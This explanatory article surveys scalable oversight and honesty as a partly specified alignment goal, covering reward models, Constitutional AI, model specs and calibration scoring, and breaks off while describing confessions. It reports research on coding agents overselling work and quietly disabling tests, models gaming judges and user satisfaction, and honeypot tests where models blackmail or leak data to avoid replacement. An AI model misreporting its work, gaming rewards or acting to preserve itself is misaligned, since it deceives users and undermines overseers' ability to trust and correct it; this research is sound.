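# Scalable oversight and AI assistance for partly specified alignment goals

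## What does it mean for an alignment goal to be partly specified?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is done through training, in which people reward some outputs and penalise others until the system produces more of what they want. This only works if someone can tell good outputs from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the branch of alignment research that deals with work people cannot reliably evaluate unaided, and many of its methods use AI to help human evaluators.

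People can only partly describe some of the most important alignment goals. Almost everyone wants an AI system to be honest, for example, and can recognise a clear violation, but nobody has written a definition of honesty that settles all the less obvious cases.

### Honesty, from plain cases to unclear ones

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer, then reports what it did. If it reports that all tests pass but the session log contains no test run, anyone with the log can judge that the claim is unsupported. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research lab Transluce gave an AI judge written instructions to search the log for a command that runs the tests and, if there is none, to treat the claim as "unsupported by construction". The judge doesn't need to know what the agent intended.

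Misreporting of this general sort is common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Transluce, drawing partly on the same public collection of sessions, put severe overselling at 1.8%. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the agent's records, while Transluce counted only blatant or seriously consequential cases, which probably explains much of the twentyfold difference.

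Transluce's instructions also include a borderline case. An agent added a link to a web dashboard, deployed the change, and listed the link under "Verified working", although the page required a login and the agent never saw it. The agent did have some evidence that the link worked, since it had written the link into the page layout and the deployment had succeeded. Transluce counts this as overselling but marks it a "tough call", meaning that a judge who read the case repeatedly would reach each verdict about half the time.

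True statements chosen to mislead, known as paltering, are harder to judge than false ones. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that describes an investment fund's strong historical returns but leaves out its high risks. Everything the assistant says may be true, so whether the answer is dishonest depends on what the listener needed to know and why the assistant left out the risks. In studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, people who rated AI answers for paltering and other evasive talk barely agreed with one another. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18.

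With belief, the standard itself becomes unclear. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two properties that ordinary speech runs together:

- **Truthful:** for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

A system that repeats a misconception it picked up in training is honest but not truthful. Truthfulness can be checked against the facts, but checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and researchers disagree about what that could mean for a language model. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good method would ascribe beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. Liang and colleagues use a cruder method, which is to put the claim to the model as a multiple-choice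 question and read off the probability it gives each answer. They also note that Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense.

Evans and colleagues prefer public standards for truthfulness over standards for honesty. They propose a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. One reason is a loophole in honesty that they call strategic delusion. If training rewards honesty and also rewards a particular falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Truthfulness closes that loophole, but it requires someone to know the truth, and often nobody does on the questions where people most want an AI system's help.

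Neither formula covers the investment fund case. Evans and colleagues want systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they treat this as part of "broad truthfulness", which they consider too vague for precise standards. In everyday use, honesty includes both saying what one believes and not trying to mislead. Only the first has a formula, and that formula depends on a disputed notion of belief.

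### Why the gaps are normal

A partly specified goal is one that people can convey through examples, principles or tests, but cannot define completely or check in every case. For example, a developer who wants honest reports could show a model reports that careful readers judged honest, or pairs of answers with the more honest one marked. She could also write down a principle such as "do not leave the user with a false impression", or build a test like the search for a test command.

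Examples, comparisons, principles and tests each leave different parts of a goal unspecified. If the examples of honest answers also happen to be short, the model may learn brevity. A comparison ranks two answers, but both may be misleading. A principle has to be interpreted. A test covers only what it measures, so if it searches for evidence that an agent ran a test suite, the agent can pass by running an irrelevant one.

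In practice people mix these forms. Transluce started from an intuitive description, had an AI model expand it into a definition, a procedure and worked examples, and edited the result by hand. The team then applied these instructions to 100 sessions, read the cases flagged as severe, and rewrote the instructions where the verdicts looked wrong. The resulting instructions specify one narrow part of honesty fairly carefully, but they still need a flag for cases that are hard to judge.

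Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such gaps shouldn't simply be put down to careless drafting, because they resemble the gaps in contracts. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every state of the world, and economists and legal scholars have long accepted that people can hardly ever write one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop. The parties can't think of everything, and drafting takes time. Writing down conditions that no court could verify is pointless. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate once they know more. All of these reasons have close parallels in the design of reward functions, the rules that assign scores to an AI system's behaviour, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude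 that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016). The robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room, and it ignores a vase that appears in its path. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even though the contract never mentions vases, because it has an implied term against breaking things. Implied terms also forbid an investment adviser from telling a client about good returns while keeping quiet about the risk. A system that learned only the express term, "State no falsehoods", would be free to mislead the client with true statements.

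The comparison is a little dated, because present-day language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and can often state the implied term when asked. But a model that knows the term may still not act on it, and another result from contract economics is more useful here. When an agent has several duties and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable duties can worsen the agent's performance on the others. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. Training a coding agent on whether its code works seems to create a similar problem. Yang and colleagues point out that current reward signals may favour correct code and completion-oriented answers, while faithful reporting is harder to measure. One response is to reward honesty separately. In a confession, for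 example, a model produces a second output that reports how far its answer complied with instructions, and this output is rewarded only for honesty.

### Stating, checking and pursuing

Three difficulties hide inside "we can't specify honesty", and a method that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

Goals about paltering (misleading people with true statements) and belief are hard to state because people don't agree on what they are asking for. A goal can also be clear but hard to check. For example, a user who sees only the final report, and not the log, can't tell whether the AI followed the rule "Do not claim to have read a file you did not open."

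Another problem is getting a model to pursue the goal outside training. Training adjusts a model based on its scored outputs, and different habits can produce the same outputs. If a developer always checks, a model that always reports honestly would get the same scores as one that reports honestly only when a check seems likely. In some sessions Transluce examined, agents noted in their reasoning that they should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them. The goal had been stated in those cases, but we can't tell from a log whether earlier training had rewarded such shortcuts or good habits had failed to carry over.

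The difficulty of getting a model to pursue a goal interacts with the difficulty of checking its work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that in his experience AI systems oversell their work and claim to be finished before they are, mostly on larger and harder tasks. These tasks also take the most effort to check. AI assistance can help people state a goal and check outputs against it, but it influences whether the model pursues the goal less directly, through any effect a better training signal has on the model's habits.

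### Reward models and reward hacking

Nobody can read every output a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to stand in for the reader. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes roughly like this:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this for many prompts.
2. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. They adjust it until the formula P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) fits the recorded choices. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
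3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.
4. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts far from where it started, because the reward model is only trustworthy on answers resembling those that people compared.

By the third step, the language model is learning from a prediction of what people would prefer, and people's preferences were already an imperfect guide to what is good for them. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it shuts its eyes. They also connect reward hacking to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The amount of bleach an office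 uses may track its cleanliness well, until someone rewards the robot for using bleach and it pours bleach down the drain. Learned rewards have a further weakness. The neural network that computes the reward may give far too high a score to some unusual kind of input, and training pushes the language model towards producing exactly such inputs.

A language model that games a partly specified goal often does so by sounding successful. Liang and colleagues set up 3,600 shopping scenarios in which an assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, had information that it lacked the feature, or had no information. They tested a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, which a false "yes" can provide until the product arrives. When the assistant had no information, it claimed the feature was present 20.9% of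 the time before RLHF and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Liang and colleagues chose the cheapest product because the incentive to give a false "yes" is strongest there. The size of the jump is therefore weak evidence about larger models on ordinary tasks, though the mechanism does predict its direction. They add that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it, a conclusion that depends on their multiple-choice measure of belief.

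AI judges can be fooled in the same way. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from the judge but not its accuracy. Persuasion alone doesn't always work, though. When Zheng and colleagues tested attacks on a GPT-4 judge, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, while structured attacks did far better.

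### Which tasks people can supervise

The scope for reward hacking depends on the task, and researchers sort tasks along two scales. The first runs from crisp to fuzzy. A task is crisp if it has clear success criteria on which experts agree, and fuzzy if it lacks them and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The second scale is how hard the task is to supervise. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as hard to supervise when human judgement of its output is systematically flawed.

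| | Easy to supervise | Hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | Checking a formal proof by computer | Judging a long informal proof that is convincing but false |
| **Fuzzy** | Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows an AI system to be safe |

Recognising a bus counts as a fuzzy task because no one can write down the rule they use to do it, even though people agree on what is a bus. That agreement lets people supervise the task well, so a model can be trained towards a goal that no one has defined.

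"Systematically flawed" is also a stronger condition than "noisy". If raters make independent mistakes about whether an answer is misleading, asking more of them helps, because the mistakes tend to cancel. If they all lack the same fact about the fund's risks, a larger group will approve the answer just as confidently, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to approve it too. The low agreement that Liang and colleagues found shows that paltering is fuzzy. It doesn't by itself show that paltering is hard to supervise, which it could be even if the raters had agreed perfectly.

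Questions about honesty fall in different parts of the table. Whether the log contains a test run is a crisp question and easy to answer, but whether an expert system's advice to a layman left out something important can be both fuzzy and hard.

### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

The phrase "scalable oversight" originally described a shortage of time. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined training an office-cleaning robot according to how happy a user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. The user could make that judgement, but couldn't spend hours on every training example, so the designers would have to rely on quicker signals such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues discussed ways to train the robot with only a small number of good judgements. In one of them, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot sees its reward on only a small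 fraction of attempts but still has to do well on all of them.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the cost of human evaluation to its difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More time can help when a person could judge the answer but hasn't had long enough to do so. It may not help when the system understands the subject far better than she does. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) included both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. In April 2026, LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* page defined the term as reliable supervision of AI systems "even as they become smarter than humans".

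What counts as progress depends on which sense of "scalable oversight" a writer has in mind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions together and finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That may be true of debate between AI systems and similar schemes for a supervisor who knows less than the system. The claim is harder to defend if the term also covers methods that save human effort, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback according to written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists Constitutional AI under scalable oversight and describes the principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

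## How can AI help people say what they want from it?

An AI system can help someone convey a partly specified goal by asking about the cases it is unsure of. Developers can also write principles for a model to apply, and use models to look for cases that the principles don't settle. These methods all rely on the system to do some of the interpreting, and it may misinterpret what people meant.

### Starting out uncertain

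In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that a robot should begin without knowing what the person wants. They wanted to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act, assumes she is acting efficiently, and infers what reward she is pursuing. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might watch someone head for the coffee machine every morning and end up wanting coffee for itself. Watching an expert is also a slow way to learn. A person teaching a robot to make coffee would point out where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what a button does.

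Researchers now usually call this model an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot. The parameter θ determines how much reward each combination of state and actions gives, and only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the person. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

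Suppose a manager asks a system for a short, honest summary of some test results. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 that she wants minor failures included and 0.3 that she wants only failures that would block a release. The summary she wants is worth 10, and the other is worth −10. Including minor failures without asking her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. If asking her first subtracts 1 for time and annoyance, and she answers correctly, the value is 10 − 1 = 9.

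Suppose a system has confidence p in its best guess about the goal, and asking a question lowers its payoff by c. It should ask whenever the expected payoff from acting on its guess, 20p − 10, is less than the payoff from asking, 10 − c. If c = 1, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%, and if it is certain of the goal, it never has a reason to ask.

The shared payoff also changes how the person should behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her while one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If she makes one of each, the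 robot will make 50 of each, for a total value of 51. She does better by giving up 0.02 on her own turn to signal that her preference is weak.

All of this depends on the system having a roughly correct model of the person. In the manager example, a system that was 97% confident she meant reading A would value acting at 9.4 and wouldn't ask. But if managers who phrase the request that way mean A only 70% of the time, acting is really worth 4. Her answers might also be unreliable. If she misunderstands the question three times in ten, asking and following her answer is worth only 3, less than the 4 from acting without asking. And if she wants something that is neither A nor B, a system that considers only those two readings can become very confident and still be wrong.

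Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested one such error in a simulation where a robot watched a person move on a grid. They varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person's movements to be. A robot that expected random movement learned nothing from watching. A robot that expected perfect movement also did badly, because many different goals would have produced the same perfect path. The robot did best when it expected some randomness in the person's movements.

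Scaling the approach up has been slow. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier assistance games as mostly small grid worlds with about ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons. The approach also has mathematical limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant learn over repeated interactions. Over time, these algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

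### Asking in ordinary language

Language models let us skip most of this machinery and ask people what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared this with having people write their own instructions. They asked 388 people about three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which invented edge cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. GPT-4 then used the paragraph or the conversation to predict each person's judgments on new cases.

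The questioning methods beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of how well GPT-4 predicted the answers, and in seven of ten when the measure also counted speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every setting, though the sample was too small to establish this for the moral questions. The advantage is modest, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

When asked about email addresses, one participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues say the difference may be noise, but the .edu case shows how someone can misstate her own standard and notice only when she sees an example. They also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's preferences and saw no sign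 of it.

More recent studies suggest that how much people mind being asked a question depends on the person and on what they want. In the human study in *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants often preferred getting a direct answer to being asked a follow-up question, but they were more receptive to questions when they wanted advice about a dilemma than when they wanted an explanation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that its 34 participants liked assistants that asked before acting and rejected suggestions that came at the wrong moment. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), reactions to questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. So the fixed penalty of 1 for asking in the manager example is a simplification, and a system would have to learn that number from the person too.

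### Putting principles in writing

A question settles what one person meant in one conversation. A developer who wants a model to be honest with millions of people needs guidance that applies before any of them has said anything. Bai and colleagues introduced a way to train a model on such guidance in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages of training:

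1. A model that already tries to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model criticises its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it. It can repeat this step with other principles.
3. Developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, meaning that they continue its training on those examples.
4. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to new prompts, and a model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle.
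5. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and then use its scores in reinforcement learning, much as they would use human comparisons in RLHF.

In the earlier investment fund example, suppose the principle is "do not leave the user with a false impression" and the first draft describes the fund's strong returns but not its risks. The critique should identify the omission, and the rewrite should add the risks. In the later stage, the judge should prefer answers that mention the risks.

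Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmfulness. They wanted to see whether AI could help supervise other AI, and to make the principles behind a model's behaviour easier to inspect. Developers could also change the objective without collecting new human labels. The drawback is that a model determines what each principle requires in each case.

The documents have since become much longer. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company calls the document a crucial part of training. Anthropic says it explains the intentions behind its guidance because it expects explanations to be more likely to cultivate good values. It also concedes that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution.

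OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Some rules are fixed, such as those against helping to build a bomb, while others are defaults that users and developers can change. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so a model shouldn't endorse a false claim just because the tone of a conversation seems to invite it. The Model Spec also includes pairs of good and bad answers to show the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification.

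OpenAI argues that even a capable model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe. In its view, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in a subject like mathematics, which has objective success criteria, but it can't by itself decide how to trade one value against another. This seems right for fuzzy tasks, because even a very intelligent model still needs to learn whether a user wants a summary to mention minor test failures, and what its developers want it to do when she hasn't said.

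### Teaching the reasons

A model can learn good behaviour from examples and still learn the wrong reason for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different synthetic documents, then trained both on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas like art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

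The method trains a model on many synthetic documents discussing its specification, after its initial training on large amounts of text and before its fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues tried this on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary one-turn conversations, so the test measured whether good behaviour carried over to a quite different setting.

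| Model | Harmful actions before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning only | Specification documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage of the extra stage shrank with more data. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning eventually did about as well without that stage, and both approaches resulted in close to zero harmful actions. The specification in this experiment gave direct guidance on self-preservation, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would behave on a subject its specification left out.

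Li, Wichers and colleagues then used the method to compare three ways of writing a specification: five bare rules, the same rules with reasons, and the same rules with enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced harmful behaviour and what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. This gives some support to Anthropic's emphasis on explanation, but the study comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and it tested five rules, far fewer than any real specification contains.

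Anthropic reports similar findings from its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used honeypots, which are fictional scenarios where a model can achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of these actions 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing to do so in very similar scenarios only lowered the rate to 15%. Training on refusals that included more reasoning about ethics lowered it to about 3%.

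They got a similar improvement from a much smaller dataset of conversations in which the assistant advised a user on an ethical dilemma but faced no temptation itself. Claude produced the data by writing a scenario, improving it, answering it, and then rewriting the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the rate of harmful behaviour to 19%, while leaving out the scenario improvement raised it only to 2%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

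Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A model can apparently learn what a document requires of Claude without fully accepting it as a description of itself.

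### Finding where the principles conflict

Explaining a principle doesn't help much if it conflicts with another one. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used AI to search for such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, and had three models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. The models also wrote versions in which the user strongly favoured one of the values. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will "definitely save us 50% on IT costs". Doing exactly as asked would mean making a promise that nobody can back up.

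Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and the models disagreed more widely in over 70,000.

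Models from different companies might disagree because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which are all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three judge models from different companies read the Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. They found that all five answers broke the Spec in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. One common conflict was between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

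Even so, at least one answer passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios. Much of the disagreement is probably over choices that the Spec leaves open. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to make weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't, but the judges found all the answers equally compliant.

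The judges also disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. This dispute is similar to the one about the investment fund, except that the parent knows what is missing, though her children may not.

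The numbers should be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues note that their list of values came from Claude's conversations, that they used mainly Claude models to measure disagreement, and that differences in earlier training could also make models diverge. Their results describe 2025 models and a version of the Model Spec that OpenAI has since revised. The method is more useful for finding passages that need work than for estimating how often a specification fails.

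### When the model's reading replaces the person's

The main objection to using AI this way is that a model may enforce its own interpretation of a principle. Suppose a model takes "be honest" to mean "state no falsehoods". In Constitutional AI, it would find nothing to criticise in the answer about the fund's returns, so the rewrite would leave out the risks too. A judge with the same interpretation would approve the rewrite, and the reward model would learn to favour such answers. The developers would still see "be honest" in their list and might assume that the model was following it. Models may also favour their own outputs when they grade them.

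The evidence from Anthropic makes this objection more pressing. The most valuable step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite answers according to its own understanding of the constitution. If that understanding had been wrong, the rewriting would presumably have spread the error just as efficiently. Policy misuse is a worse version of the problem, because in those cases the model's interpretation of a rule happens to permit what it already tended to do.

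One response is to show people the disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting human feedback on the scenarios their method finds and incorporating it into the specification. Nobody could review 300,000 scenarios, but a team could review a few hundred on which models or judges disagree. It could decide, for example, whether the homeschool answer should have mentioned what it left out, then add that case to the specification as an example. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a similar method for individuals, which turns what a model has inferred about someone's preferences into a written summary so that the person can check it for misunderstandings.

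Another reply is to keep revising the text. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and one of its stated reasons for changing the document is ambiguity that leads reasonable readers to different behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the document. OpenAI also uses these tests to check whether models interpret it as intended. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes specify more of what honesty requires.

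These replies work best when a misreading makes the models disagree. If every model takes honesty to mean stating no falsehoods, none will flag the fund answer and nobody will review it. Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Whether that refusal was a mistake is debatable, but searching only for disagreement would have missed it. People would also need to read a random sample of the cases where the models agreed.

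The reviewers may disagree too, as raters did about paltering. OpenAI says that its staff can often reach consensus once they write the tradeoffs down precisely, but they are a small group, and the wider public may remain split. Developers could handle this by setting a default that each user can change. That works for the manager who wants a shorter summary, but not for an investment adviser who tells the system to leave out a fund's risks, because the client who needs protection isn't the one giving the instructions.

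## Can training reward honesty when nobody can check every answer?

A model may know its principles about honesty and still learn from its rewards that bluffing scores better. The usual way of grading rewards bluffing even on questions with ground truth, where the problem should be easiest to fix. Ground truth here means a correct answer that developers know independently of the model and of whoever judges it.

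### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some errors like this happen because the facts being learned follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only its initial training to invent at least 20% of birthdays. This doesn't explain why later training fails to teach the model to say "I don't know".

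"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models bluff largely because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth 0. Even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right about one time in 365, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who train or compare models on such scores will therefore favour models that bluff.

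Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may lead the model to score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. They argue that adding a separate honesty test won't help much if the best-known tests continue to reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a stated penalty for mistakes to existing tests. The instructions would give a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure would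 average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, so it should answer, while one that is 10% sure would average −8 and should say it doesn't know.

### Scoring stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and score that estimate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score rewards calibration by giving a model that reports confidence q a score of −(1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so the best possible score is 0.

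Suppose an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right:

- If the model reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21.
- If it reports 1, its expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.30.

For any true probability p and reported confidence q, the expected score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Misreporting confidence doesn't change the first term and always lowers the second. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards people for reporting their real probabilities.

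If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by answering "Paris" to every chemistry question and reporting a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by adding one point for a correct answer. A calibrated model's expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is the probability that its answer is correct, so it does best when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its real confidence.

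Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would not work here. The logarithmic score can punish a confident mistake without limit. Under that rule, a model with an even chance of being right would expect about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

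| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the model became well calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. On the other datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training. The Brier reward roughly halved the original calibration error, but the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points. Researchers are still adjusting the method; *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

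Calibration is only a small part of honesty. A calibrated model could say with well-founded confidence that an investment fund had strong returns and still leave out the risks. A calibration score also concerns whether an answer is right, while many lies that matter to users are about what the model did, such as claiming to have run tests that it never ran.

The Brier score also depends on an answer key. If the key contains a popular misconception, training will reward a model for repeating it confidently, even if the model previously gave the correct answer. Without a key, developers have to get a model to report the information it has when nobody can check the answer. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

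### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty about a model's own conduct without knowing whether it behaved well. The training works like this:

1. The model answers a request, and the developers reward the answer as usual for being correct, helpful, safe and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession.
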